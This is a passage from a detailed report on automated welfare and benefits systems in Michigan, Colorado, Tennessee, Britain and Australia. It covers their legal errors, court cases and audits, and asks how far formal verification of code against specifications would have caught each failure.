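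Investigators may have received cases with stronger evidence, so the 44 per cent error rate may not mean that human involvement halved the errors. Staff also used the same logic trees as the computer, and those trees required them to find fraud when a claimant had not replied.

### Who designed it and who paid

The agency wrote the logic trees and had final say over the whole system. FAST Enterprises, a software company, coded the rules and configured nearly all of MiDAS. CSG Government Solutions, a consultancy, advised the agency and managed the project. CSG recommended income spreading when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied usable figures, and wanted staff to become less reluctant to find fraud. It also recommended that an examiner review the computer's decisions, but the agency did not adopt this. Yet the state relied on CSG's expertise for the tender document, which called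 for a system that could decide every type of issue without staff.

Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against the fraud logic trees and that his advice went "unheeded". He had not reviewed whether income spreading was legal. Sharon Moffet-Massey, the agency's director from April 2014, could order changes to the system. She testified that she knew of no real problems with it, but she had the automatic fraud decisions switched off in August 2015 after staff warned her that MiDAS was finding fraud too often. The head of the unit that collected the debts said she had no power to stop collecting them.

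Three lawsuits followed. One of them, *Zynda v. Arwood*, changed the agency's practice but brought no damages. *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes the settlement, in which the agency agreed to tie wages to particular weeks and to send fraud findings by post as well as email. Michigan also passed a law against fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. Kohl notes that the state cut the maximum penalty as well, from four times the overpayment to an amount equal to it.

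*Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a class action against the state, took almost nine years. The Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* explains that a 2019 ruling limited it to people whose money the state first took on or after 9 March 2015, which excluded people like Mendyk, who had lost money earlier. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the claimants could seek damages under the state constitution, and the state settled for $20 million. About 3,200 people had joined by the time a judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024, according to Bridge Michigan. That is an average of $6,250 each before legal fees. Separately, the agency had said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

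*Cahoo v. SAS* was a federal case against individual officials and the contractors. Officials have qualified immunity, which protects them from damages unless they violated clearly established law. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the claim go ahead. It reasoned that new technology does not excuse officials from established constitutional duties, according to Midpage's summary (2019). At that stage the judges had to assume the allegations were true. By 2023 they had evidence, and they ruled for the supervisors because the claimants had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law (Justia, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, 2023).

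FAST argued that it only did what the state told it to do. The district judge rejected this argument and compared it to the defence of "just following orders". Four claimants settled with FAST and CSG for $180,000, so no jury decided how much blame the contractors deserved. Both companies maintained they would have won at trial, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*.

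### Penalties that were too low

During the pandemic, MiDAS had the opposite problem. A state audit published in December 2023 found that the agency had set fraud penalties too low about half the time and may have missed the chance to charge another $840 million. In a sample of 25 misrepresentation cases, 84 per cent had a missing or incorrect penalty, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Unemployment agency undercalculated penalties for fraud*.

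Congress had created new unemployment programmes in 2020, and nobody had programmed MiDAS to apply the required penalties to them. In *Performance Audit Fraud and Investigation Activities* (2023), the agency told the auditors that it had been trying to pay people quickly when weekly claims reached 77 times their normal level. It also depended on its vendor to change the system. The agency asked for a correction in June 2022, and lawyers were still reviewing the request when it replied to the auditors in late 2023. As with the raised income limit, a proof that MiDAS followed its 2013 rules would have stayed valid throughout.

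Michigan hired the consultancy Deloitte to build a replacement, MiUI, at an estimated cost of $78 million. It fully launched on 9 November 2026. *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (Briscoe, 2026) reports that the state wants to automate routine tasks so that staff can spend more time on unusual claims. MiUI still sends fact-finding questionnaires, for example to people who appear to have missed a deadline during the changeover. The agency has promised to review those cases individually and expects to excuse most of them, according to *UIA launches new unemployment system, MiUI* (Daily Press, 2026).

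### The four questions

**Was the coded rule the law?** No, fraud required intent, but the logic trees checked instead for a missed deadline or a ticked box. Michigan law also required the agency to appoint representatives to examine claims and determine the facts, and the district court held that a computer program was clearly not a representative. The US Department of Labor formally found in November 2015 that automatic fraud decisions broke federal rules. As with Robodebt, an attempt to prove that the code met the legal test would have failed, in this case because no input recorded intent.

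The code mostly followed the rule when it made fraud findings. Kohl cites the vendor's view that MiDAS worked as the state intended, though claimants alleged that it sometimes failed to send questionnaires. A clearer coding error came in April 2020, when a developer put two steps in the wrong order. For about six weeks, the system could pay a new claim before the fraud-screening program had checked it. "No first payment before the fraud check" is easy to write as a specification, and an attempt to prove that the code met it would have exposed the mistake.

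The input facts were often false. Averaging distorted correct wage totals, as it did in Robodebt, and many addresses were out of date. In 15 per cent of the 6,872 reversals, the agency changed its decision after it reached the claimant and learned something new. A phone call before the original decision might have had the same result.

**Could the person contest the result, and did anyone answer for it?** People could appeal within 30 days, but many first heard of the finding when the state took their tax refund. The agency did not mention in its notices that it could accept a late appeal for good cause. The claimants also alleged that the agency left more than 90 per cent of calls about appeals unanswered. Kohl, who has represented claimants, wrote in 2024 that the agency was still taking wages from some people who had missed the appeal deadline. The state paid for nearly all of the refunds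 and compensation, and the courts held no official personally liable.

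## Welfare eligibility engines in Colorado, Tennessee and Britain

MiDAS decided only whether someone had lied to get unemployment benefit. An eligibility engine applies all the rules of one or more benefits to every household to work out who qualifies, and for how much. Colorado's engine used hundreds of rules that contradicted the law. In Tennessee, the main problem was the data. Britain's program correctly applied a regulation that produced results the Court of Appeal found irrational. A conformance proof would have helped most in Colorado, provided that somebody had first written a correct specification.

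### Colorado's 900 wrong rules

The Colorado Benefits Management System (CBMS) began deciding claims in September 2004. It covered food stamps, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and other benefits, and caseworkers reviewed its results before issuing them. The law professor Danielle Citron, in *Technological Due Process* (2008), drew on the notes that accompanied each correction to the system. By April 2007, she found, programmers had coded more than 900 incorrect rules into it. Four of them show the range:

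| What CBMS did | What the law required |
|---|---|
| Applied income and asset limits to Medicaid for patients with breast or cervical cancer | No such limits |
| Refused Medicaid to pregnant women "not in an approved facility" | No such condition |
| Stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems | A drug conviction disqualifies someone only if the court found misuse of food stamps |
| Gave food stamps to college students who worked too few hours | Students had to work 20 hours a week |

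CBMS made as many as 11,000 errors a month and hundreds of thousands in all. State auditors found at least one error in 72 per cent of the food stamp applications they sampled and 41 per cent of the Medicaid cases, though staff may have made some of those errors. The federal government sought more than $10 million from Colorado for overpaid food stamps.

Corrections were slow. A newspaper reported the cancer rule in May 2005, but the state didn't fix it until March 2007. In the meantime, caseworkers entered fictitious data to get the right result from the program, and officials published 5,943 pages of instructions for such workarounds. Anyone who later traced one of those decisions would have found that the result was correct but based on false data.

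The caseworkers' review did not stop the errors. Citron attributes this to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it. Staff who rely on a program for complicated rules may also lose the knowledge they need to check it.

### What a proof would have caught

For the cancer rule, C(p) means that person p meets all the conditions the law sets for this coverage, and L and A are the income and asset limits that CBMS added.

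- Specification: the program covers p if and only if C(p).
- CBMS: the program covers p if and only if C(p), income(p) ≤ L and assets(p) ≤ A.

An attempt to prove that CBMS met the specification would fail for any patient who satisfies C(p) but earns L + 1 dollars. Proof tools can often report such a counterexample, which would have revealed the unlawful limit. The student rule fails in the opposite direction, because CBMS left out a condition that the law contains. The specification needs "if and only if" to catch both errors. If it said only that eligible people must receive the benefit, a program that paid everyone in Colorado would satisfy it.

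Whether a proof would have caught the errors depends on where the specification came from. The corrections were to "decision tables", the layer that holds the business rules. If EDS, the contractor that programmed CBMS, had copied its specification from those tables, the unlawful income limit would have been in both the specification and the program, and the proof would have succeeded despite the error. To catch it, someone would have had to write the conditions for several benefits directly from the statutes. That person would make mistakes too, and later experiments have measured how often people and AI models do so when they encode law. But two teams working separately from the same statute would probably make different mistakes, and a proof tool would expose each place where their versions disagreed.

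Ordinary testing would have found many of the errors for much less money than a proof. Colorado piloted CBMS for only 20 days in a few counties before using it statewide, and EDS did not test whether the coded rules matched policy. In a 2007 audit of a similar system in Texas, four of six food stamp test cases produced the wrong answer. A proof is worth the extra expense for combinations of facts that no tester thinks of. One of Colorado's rules, for example, wrongly ignored a child's earnings when the child was the head of the household.

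### Translation as policymaking

Citron argues that programmers who distort a rule in this way have made new policy, whether they meant to or not. American agencies traditionally either decide individual cases, which requires notice to the person and often a hearing, or make general rules, which usually requires inviting public comment. A programmer who adds an income limit to a Medicaid category changes the rule for everyone in that category, but the public doesn't see the change or get to comment on it.

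Her example is a woman of 60 who loses her apartment, stays with her sister for two weeks and then sleeps on the streets. Federal law counts people as homeless even while they are staying temporarily in someone else's home, for up to 90 days, and homelessness can increase a food stamp allotment. CBMS requires the caseworker to enter the woman's living situation and then whether she is a "beggar", a question that no federal or state policy called for. The system classifies her as not homeless. The caseworker may have misunderstood the stay with her sister, or the program may wrongly exclude people who stay with relatives. The "beggar" answer may also have affected the result. CBMS kept no record of how it reached this result, so she cannot tell whether to dispute the facts or the rule.

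A coding error can have the effect of a policy, although it is fair to object that nobody with authority chose it and a court would refuse to uphold it. Ryan Calo and Citron acknowledge in *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) that programmers embedded wrong rules more often by mistake or inattention than on purpose. The lack of intent made little difference to the cancer patients, because the income limit governed their cases for at least two years. The argument is even stronger for a vague standard such as "reasonable efforts", because even a careful programmer has to make policy by choosing what it means.

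A conformance proof would move this choice from the programmer to whoever writes the specification. That could be an improvement, because a specification is shorter than the code and an agency could publish it for comment. But Ho, Martin and colleagues report in *Evaluation as Due Process* that understaffed state agencies are experimenting with AI in benefits administration, and that one claims its system taught itself the state's eligibility rules. That system may have no human-written rules for the public to comment on.

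### Tennessee: the right test on the wrong record

TennCare, Tennessee's Medicaid programme, covers about 1.7 million people. In 2019 it introduced the Tennessee Eligibility Determination System (TEDS), which can approve or end coverage without human involvement. Thirty-five children and adults sued in 2020 in a class action, *A.M.C. v. Smith*. After a five-day trial, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) found that TennCare had violated the Medicaid Act, the constitutional right to due process and the Americans with Disabilities Act.

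Tennessee has more than 40 eligibility categories. Someone who fails the test for one may pass another, so TEDS is supposed to try them all before it ends anyone's coverage. It did this badly for disabled people who received, or had once received, Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal cash benefit. Two of the categories for former recipients treat income very differently:

- **Disabled Adult Child**, for some people who became disabled before the age of 22: Social Security income does not count at all.
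- **Pickle**, named after an amendment to federal law: Social Security income counts, except for cost-of-living increases since the person lost SSI.

Suppose a man's only income is $1,200 a month from Social Security, $150 of it comes from cost-of-living increases since he lost SSI, and the income limit is $800. (The figures are invented.) His countable income is $1,050 under Pickle and zero under Disabled Adult Child, so he qualifies only under the latter.

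Michael Hill was in roughly this position. When TennCare moved his data into TEDS in January 2019, the conversion put him in the Pickle category instead of Disabled Adult Child. TEDS calculated that his income was too high and began to end his coverage. It should then have found him eligible as a Disabled Adult Child, but TennCare did not properly load the indicators for that category until April 2023. Hill's sister appealed in May 2019, and lawyers sent evidence of the correct category in June. TennCare returned him to that category in April 2020.

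Other people lost coverage because of different data errors. The conversion merged DiJuana Davis's family with another family that had the same case number in the old system. TennCare then sent her letters to the wrong address, received no reply, and ended coverage for her and her five children. She had to go without an operation that TennCare had already approved. Carlissa Caudill, who had advanced lung disease, qualified automatically because she was receiving SSI, but TEDS did not detect this. The questionnaire TennCare sent her had no question about SSI. She went two months without coverage and avoided treatment because she could not pay for it.

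#### The "every category" defence

The state's main defence resembled a conformance claim, arguing that TEDS follows business rules that test every person against every category in order. It attributed wrong outcomes to inaccurate data, a worker's mistake or some defect that had not stopped the system from testing every category. Engineers could perhaps have proved that the program evaluates every category for every record before it ends coverage. Hill would still have lost coverage, because the test for his category would have run, found no indicator and returned "no".

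The judge rejected the defence. He held that TennCare could not separate itself from its software or workers, and that reviewing a case without access to the relevant facts "functionally" ignores the category.

A better specification could have distinguished "no" from "unknown" and let TEDS end coverage only if the answer for every category was "no". A file with a missing indicator would then have gone to a person. A proof that TEDS met this specification would have been valuable to Hill. But staff would have had to review every incomplete file, and before the pandemic TennCare was processing about 100,000 renewals and 200,000 other eligibility checks a month, so the temptation to treat a blank as "no" is easy to understand.

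Even this specification would not protect someone whose record contained a definite but false "no". From 2020, TennCare addressed this problem for SSI by asking the Social Security Administration to confirm that a person had stopped receiving SSI before relying on that information.

#### Letters that were untrue

TEDS also assembles the letters, using if-then statements to add sentences to a template. Every decision notice included the words "we looked at you for different kinds of coverage". Hill's sister took this to mean that TennCare had considered the Disabled Adult Child category. The court found such assurances untrue and misleading, because TEDS could not reliably assess several categories. A proof could have shown that TEDS included the sentence whenever the template required it, but that would not have shown that the sentence was true.

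Until December 2022, TennCare's notices cited an entire 95-page set of eligibility rules as their legal basis, although federal law requires them to cite the specific regulation. TennCare knew this but prioritized other system changes, and more than 179,000 people received a notice with the general citation. The notices also didn't tell people that they had 90 days to send missing papers and have coverage restored from the date it ended. Officials said they feared people would delay if they knew, but offered no credible evidence that they would.

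The enrollees succeeded at least in part on nine of the 15 issues. But the judge found that they had not established, for instance, that each notice had to explain why the person did not qualify under each of the 40-odd categories. He also acknowledged that TEDS works as intended for hundreds of thousands of people.

Deloitte designed and built TEDS and still had the maintenance contract at the time of the ruling. In 2005 it had counted 175 defects in the Medicaid rules of Colorado's system. Kimberly Hagan, TennCare's director of member services, had the final say on the design and later changes. The enrollees sued TennCare's director in his official capacity and asked for coverage and better procedures rather than damages, so the court did not need to divide the blame between the state and Deloitte.

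The ruling settled liability but not the remedy. The judge sent the parties to mediation, with a hearing on relief to follow if it failed, according to the Tennessee Justice Center's *A.M.C. v. Smith, Middle District of Tennessee*. In September 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee clarified in its *Agreed Order Granting Motion to Alter or Amend the Judgment* (2024) that the decision was neither final nor open to appeal. The centre, which represents the enrollees, describes the case as ongoing in *Litigation*.

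### Britain: two salaries in one month

Universal credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age, including many who have jobs. The Department for Work and Pensions calculates it for monthly assessment periods, which start on a date set by when each person's claim began. Employers report wages to the tax authority as they pay them, and the department's program uses those reports to reduce the award automatically.

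In 2019–20, a parent who received help with rent could earn £287 in an assessment period without losing any benefit. Above that, the award fell by 63p for each extra pound. With M for the maximum award and E for earnings of more than £287, the formula is:

award = M − 0.63 × (E − 287)

A single mother, for example, might have a maximum award of £1,200 and take-home pay of £800, which arrives on the last working day of each month. Her assessment periods run from the 30th to the 29th. In November 2019 the 30th was a Saturday, so her employer paid her on Friday the 29th.

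| Assessment period | Paydays | Earnings | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October to 29 November | 31 October, 29 November | £1,600 | £372.81 |
| 30 November to 29 December | none | £0 | £1,200.00 |
| Total | | £1,600 | £1,572.81 |

With one salary in each period, she would have received £876.81 twice, or £1,753.62. She loses £180.81 because the £287 allowance for the second period goes unused (0.63 × £287 = £180.81). The timing makes this worse, because the small award reaches her in early December and her next wages don't come until the 31st.

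Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady, and three other working single mothers had this problem and challenged the department in court. The regulations based earned income "in respect of" an assessment period on the amounts received in that period. The department read this literally and counted wages in the period when they arrived. In January 2019 the High Court held that the department had misread the regulations and that they allowed an adjustment when two months' salaries arrived in one period.

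In *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson* (2020), the Court of Appeal instead accepted the department's reading of the wording, but the women still won because the court held that the failure to make an exception for these claimants was irrational. In English law, a decision is irrational if no reasonable minister could have made it, and courts seldom make that finding.

The department had argued that such a large benefit needs clear rules, that other groups would also ask for exceptions, and that an adjustment would require either costly changes to an automated system or manual work. These considerations were relevant, and courts usually leave them to ministers. But Lady Justice Rose, who gave the main judgment, found that they could not justify leaving this problem unsolved. The affected group was easy to define. Its members' awards fluctuated because of how their payday happened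 to line up with the date of their claim, which undermined the policy of making work pay and getting claimants used to monthly budgeting. The department had no policy reason to want that result.

The court declared the treatment unlawful and left the department to choose a solution. Amended regulations took effect in November 2020 and let officials move one of two monthly salaries into a different assessment period. The ruling was narrow, and in 2021 the Court of Appeal rejected a similar challenge by Sharon Pantellerisco, who was paid every four weeks. In most months the program compared four weeks of her wages with a monthly threshold, so it limited her benefits as if she worked too little.

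A proof that the program followed the department's reading would have succeeded both before and after the High Court ruled. Formal methods could still have helped if someone had stated a different requirement, that a person whose monthly salary and circumstances stay the same should receive the same award each month. The program fails that requirement, and a proof tool could have produced a calendar like the one above as a counterexample. But an official would first have had to think of the requirement, and then treat the failure as a reason to change the regulations.

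### The four questions

Colorado's coded rules differed from the law in more than 900 places. Tennessee's business rules also had defects, and its notice template violated federal law by design, but many of the wrongful terminations had other causes. In Britain, the courts disagreed about whether the coded rule matched the law. An engineer who wrote a specification from the High Court's 2019 judgment would have had to replace it in 2020, although the regulation had not changed.

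It is hard to say whether Colorado's code followed the rules, because Citron's count does not distinguish between programs that departed from their decision tables and tables that were themselves wrong. In Tennessee, a computer error ended coverage for Skai, a child with spina bifida, when TEDS should have moved her to a transitional form of Medicaid. A conformance proof might have caught that error. In Britain, the universal credit software did what the department specified.

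**Were the input facts true?** Colorado's caseworkers entered false facts on purpose. In Tennessee, wrong addresses, merged households and missing indicators caused much of the harm. The British wage reports were accurate to the day, and less precise dates from employers would have reduced the problem.

**Could the person contest the result, and was anyone held accountable?** One Colorado family received 71 conflicting notices about Medicaid in six months, and staff could not check the system's past decisions because it could not produce a history of them. Lawyers also brought a class action in Colorado.

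In Tennessee, TennCare received 88,604 timely appeals about terminations and renewals between March 2019 and October 2022, and resolved 84 per cent in the person's favour without a hearing. Some of these people may have supplied a missing document, so the figure is not an error rate. Another 5,767 appeals ended without a hearing, a favourable decision or a withdrawal. TennCare closed appeals that it thought raised no "valid factual dispute", including one from a mother who said that she had never received its letter and that her children were eligible. The court held that this policy, as TennCare enforced it, unlawfully denied people hearings.

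British claimants can see part of the calculation on statements in their online accounts. The Child Poverty Action Group, a charity that represented the other three women in Johnson's case, found in *Computer Says 'No!'* (2019) that these statements often lacked the detail people needed to check an award, such as how the department had calculated the housing amount. A claimant in Johnson's position could see the doubled earnings on her statement and understand what had happened, but until the regulations changed, the official who answered her complaint had no exception to apply.

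## Australia's jobseeker penalties: the law changed and the program did not

British officials could not make an exception for Danielle Johnson until the regulations changed. In April 2022, Australia's parliament gave officials the power to make exceptions, but the program that cancelled benefits had no step where they could use it. Over the next 27 months, the government unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 job seekers.

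### Demerits, zones and penalties

The Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in July 2018, penalises people on unemployment benefits who miss compulsory tasks such as job searches and appointments. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy. Services Australia, the successor to the department that ran Robodebt, pays the benefits and imposes the penalties. Most job seekers deal with an outside provider that the government hires to help them find work. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) sets out the steps:

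1. Everyone starts in the Green Zone. If someone misses a task without a valid reason, the provider records a demerit and the person moves to the Warning Zone.
2. After three demerits, the provider interviews the person to check that the tasks suit them. After five, Services Australia makes its own assessment. If it finds the person capable of the tasks, they enter the Penalty Zone. If not, they return to the Green Zone.
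3. In the Penalty Zone, the first failure without a reasonable excuse costs one week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. After the third, the person loses the payment altogether, and has to wait four weeks and apply again.

In 2025 the payment was usually between A$715 and A$837 a fortnight, so a cancellation cost at least A$1,430. The estimated poverty line for a single adult was A$978 a fortnight.

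### "Must" becomes "may"

Section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 governs these penalties. It originally stated that if a person had persistently failed to meet their obligations and had no reasonable excuse, the Secretary, who heads DEWR, "must" reduce or cancel the payment. On 8 April 2022, an amendment changed "must" to "may". For someone with a third failure in the Penalty Zone, the two versions work like this:

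```
BEFORE 8 APRIL 2022            FROM 8 APRIL 2022

if third_failure               if third_failure
and not reasonable_excuse:     and not reasonable_excuse:
    cancel                         official weighs the
                                   person's circumstances
                                   if cancelling is appropriate:

cancel
                                   otherwise:

do not cancel
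```

The government's explanatory memorandum gave the example of a person who misses a morning appointment but attends later that day. Suppose a second person misses the same appointment and never gets in touch, and neither person has a reasonable excuse. For both people, the program's inputs are third_failure = true and reasonable_excuse = false. The new law lets an official penalise only the second person, but a deterministic program with only those two inputs must treat them alike. Robodebt's averaging formula also could not distinguish between people with identical inputs.

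Programmers could add a field for "attended later that day", which would separate these two people. But the Act doesn't list the circumstances that matter, so no fixed set of fields would be complete.

### The official who answered one question

A Services Australia official was involved in every one of these cancellations. The official investigated the third failure, spoke to the job seeker and decided whether they had a reasonable excuse. If the official accepted the excuse, the payment continued. If not, the official recorded the failure and the program immediately cancelled the payment. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the program constrained officials from using their new discretion, and that officials did not consider using it.

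The Commonwealth Ombudsman's second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), shows that these officials rejected 27 per cent of the 18,170 Penalty Zone failures they investigated between April 2022 and July 2024. Common reasons were illness and confusion about the time or place of an appointment. The officials were therefore not just approving whatever reached them, and human review worked reasonably well on the question they were asked. But nobody asked them to decide whether to cancel a payment.

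### Three specifications

Write F for a third failure, E for a reasonable excuse, and W for an official having weighed the person's circumstances and chosen cancellation. An engineer could then write any of three specifications:

- **The 2018 law:** the program cancels if and only if F and not E.
- **"May" as a permission:** the program cancels only if F and not E.
- **"May" as a discretion:** the program cancels only if F, not E, and W.

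The unchanged program satisfies the first specification, so a proof from 2018 would have stayed valid after the amendment. The program also satisfies the second, because a program that always cancels when it may cancel never exceeds the permission. Someone who updated the specification by translating the new word literally would therefore have obtained a new proof.

Only the third specification exposes the error. Its counterexample, in which F is true and both E and W are false, describes all 985 unlawful cancellations (some people lost their payment more than once). But section 42AF(2) does not mention W. The duty to weigh the circumstances comes from the general legal principle that someone who has a discretion must actually consider how to use it. Under that principle, a cancellation made without this consideration is unlawful even if an official would have chosen it, so comparing the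 program's results with the correct ones would not reliably find the error.

Engineers could reduce the risk of an outdated specification by linking each part of it to a section of the Act. An amendment to that section would then suspend the proof until somebody confirmed or rewrote the linked part. This would help in the invented case of the A$600 income limit, where nobody told the software team about the change. In the real case, the two agencies had discussed the change from "must" to "may" a year before it took effect and decided that they did not need to act, so they would probably have confirmed the old specification.

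### How the agencies missed it

When DEWR sent Services Australia a draft of the bill in April 2021, it explained that replacing "must" with "may" would add flexibility but that it did not want to change any processes. Services Australia asked for more detail about the new wording and called a meeting "critically important". The agencies met on 27 April, and DEWR wrote afterwards that it understood there would be no effect on Services Australia. Within DEWR, the policy team assumed that the lawyers knew how the automation worked, and the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood the new wording.

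DEWR told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that the amendment was meant to reflect existing practice. The explanatory memorandum supports this account, but parliament enacted a broad discretion.

Quality checks did not find the error either. DEWR tested whether its software matched the business rules, not whether those rules matched the Act. A proof that the software conformed to the business rules would have been a more thorough version of the same test. Services Australia checked for decisions that legislation didn't support, but its staff assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful.

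Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR received their draft advice in March 2024 and stopped these cancellations on 4 July. The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped them as soon as the lawyers raised the issue, but he found that it knew enough by March to stop them.

Stopping the program was also difficult. Under another provision, section 42AM, people lose their payment if they don't meet a "reconnection requirement", such as contacting their provider, within four weeks. The Secretary paused these cancellations on 24 September 2024, but the system cancelled another 45 people's payments between October and December, according to Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), a review that DEWR commissioned.

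Parliament had foreseen some of the danger. The Act that introduced "may" also required the Secretary to make a Digital Protections Framework, a legal instrument covering natural justice, human rights, transparency, privacy and accessibility. More than three years later, the Secretary had still not made it. DEWR had drafted a framework but deferred it after the Robodebt inquiry to wait for government-wide rules on automation. The Ombudsman responded that the Secretary could have made the instrument and revised it later.

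### Whose decision was it?

Section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the Secretary arrange for computer programs to make social security decisions, and treats those decisions as the Secretary's own. This largely removes the objection raised by a Michigan court, which held that a computer could not be the representative the law required.

Deeming gives the decision a legal author, so the person affected has something to appeal against and the department can't disown its software. It also did little harm while the law used the word "must", because the Secretary had nothing to weigh. Once the wording changed to "may", section 6A attributed to the Secretary a choice that nobody had made. The section couldn't make up for that lack of consideration, and the Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful despite it.

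Deloitte warned that if someone challenged an outcome, DEWR would struggle to show "who, if anyone, made the actual decision" and what they had considered. The firm received no record of human decision-making. The Ombudsman's staff viewed recordings of four Services Australia investigations, so some records existed, but officials in such investigations were deciding about jobseekers' excuses.

In practice, deeming makes an office responsible, though the person who holds it may never have heard of the case. The Ombudsman made his findings against the two agencies, which accepted the recommendations that applied to them. Simon Duggan has since become Secretary.

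### What Deloitte found in the software

Deloitte could not assure DEWR that the system reliably produced lawful results. DEWR gave Deloitte a catalogue of more than 370 business rules, but had not consistently linked them to legislation or policy. The catalogue also mixed rules about job seekers with rules that only kept the software running. Years of hasty changes had made the code unstable. Although the system was rule-based, staff could barely trace its decisions and had to reverse-engineer the program to learn how it had handled a particular person.

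The Ombudsman's timeline lists four earlier errors that affected 1,326 people in total. In one, the program moved 88 people into the Penalty Zone before Services Australia had finished assessing them. Two others kept people there too long, and the repairs introduced a fourth, which wrongly imposed 99 penalties on 73 people. Deloitte objected to calling such errors "defects", because they came mainly from developers mistranslating the policy rather than from technical faults.

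Formal verification is well suited to catching errors like these. "Nobody enters the Penalty Zone without a completed assessment" is a short specification that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement, and an attempt in 2018 to prove that the program met it would have failed. Engineers could also have rerun the proofs after each repair.

Deloitte reissued its report in September 2025 to correct faulty citations and errors in its summary of the *Amato* case, and stated that its findings were unaffected. It put the detected error rate below 0.01 per cent and considered this too low to justify suspending the whole framework. That rate counts only known software errors and divides them by every case the system processed, including those of people who were never close to a penalty. The error rate for cancellations under section 42AF(2) between April 2022 and July 2024 was 100 per cent.

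### Compensation for a choice nobody made

DEWR decided to compensate only people who would have kept their payment if an official had used the discretion lawfully. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended compensation for 651 of the 964. Of these, 604 had received a total of about A$873,000, or A$1,445 each on average.

After Robodebt, officials could identify who was owed a refund by checking whether a debt involved averaging. The jobseeker cancellations have no equivalent check, because officials have to guess how someone would have used a discretion years ago. DEWR defended its approach by saying that the compensation scheme requires it to assess each person's actual loss. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found this neither fair nor reasonable, because people had to find old evidence to remedy the agencies' mistake. DEWR's first letter didn't tell them when the cancellation had happened. Paying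 the other 313 people the same average amount would have cost roughly A$450,000.

First Nations people made up 46 per cent of those affected, compared with 16 per cent of people using the provider-based service. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as homelessness, mental illness or poor literacy. An official with a real choice could have taken these circumstances into account.

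### The restart in October 2026

DEWR accepted the second report's recommendations too in its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025). In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Duggan (2026) promised that section 42AF(2) penalties would stay paused until safeguards were in place, and expected them to resume in the first quarter of 2027. The government has committed to involving a person in key decisions and to applying discretion where the law requires it.

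DEWR's *Assuring integrity targeted compliance framework* confirms that two other penalties resumed on 26 October 2026: section 42AM cancellations and suspensions for people who refuse work. The Digital Protections Framework is still a draft, four and a half years after parliament required it.

The resumed cancellations affect far more people than the 985 that began the scandal. In *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations that were unlawfully operated*, the Antipoverty Centre (2026) puts cancellations of this kind at more than 80,000 in a single year before the pause. The centre and four other organisations, all members of DEWR's reference group, argue that the department has not shown how it will prevent unlawful decisions. Brookes (2026) reports in *'Flawed and dangerous' welfare compliance reboot* that DEWR points to IT changes and better guidance and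 training.

### The four questions

The law changed on 8 April 2022, and the program's rule for the third penalty no longer matched it. A proof that the program met its 2018 specification would have been just as valid after the change as before it.

The code followed the rule when it cancelled payments after a third failure, but not always when it moved people between zones. It also counted the four weeks allowed for reconnecting from the wrong notice, which gave people two days too few. Trying to prove that the code met the Act's time limit would have exposed this error.

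The facts entered into the system were often wrong. Apart from the failures that Services Australia rejected, DEWR's own reviews removed almost one in five of the provider-recorded failures they examined. In the Penalty Zone, the system suspended a person's payment as soon as a provider reported a failure, so people could lose income while proving that the report was wrong.

**Could the person contest the result, and did anyone answer for it?** A job seeker could appeal against the cancellation, but not against the five demerits or the capability assessment that had put them in the Penalty Zone. Services Australia's template letter said the person had no reasonable excuse, without explaining why, and mentioned the right to a review in small print at the end. It did not tell them that an official should also have considered whether to cancel at all.

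## Australia's aged care assessment tool: a fixed result nobody may change

The program used in Australia's home care scheme for older people has an override function, but the law does not let assessors use it to change how much ongoing care the government will fund. This is the reverse of the jobseeker scheme, where the law gave officials a choice that the program prevented them from making.

The scheme, Support at Home, began on 1 November 2025 together with a new Aged Care Act. An assessor interviews the older person and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). The national audit office's (ANAO) *Aged care single assessment system* describes the next step as a rules-based algorithm. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home program* (2026), the algorithm places the person in one of eight classes for ongoing care, each with a quarterly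 budget. A separate algorithm sets their priority in the queue for that care.

According to Mable's *What do Support at Home classifications mean?*, class 1 was worth A$10,731 a year in November 2025 and class 8 was worth A$78,106. Moving from class 3 to class 4 added A$7,731 a year.

### From an interview to a funding class

The department released internal papers under freedom of information law. These papers, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), describe an algorithm with three layers:

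1. It works out from the answers what the person can do unaided.
2. It assesses how well the person's current help meets their needs.
3. It looks for "compounding factors", which make someone's care more complex than that of other people with similar results in the first two layers.

An assessment delegate then formally decides the class. The Act requires the delegate to follow the criteria in the Aged Care Rules, a legal instrument made under the Act.

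The Rules spell out the first two layers but leave out the regression equations used in the third. In its simplest form, a regression equation multiplies each factor by a weight and adds up the results. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final draft of the new Aged Care Rules* (2025) called compounding factors significant if, taken together, they indicate "significantly higher care needs" than those of people with similar scores. That definition doesn't include any weights or a cut-off.

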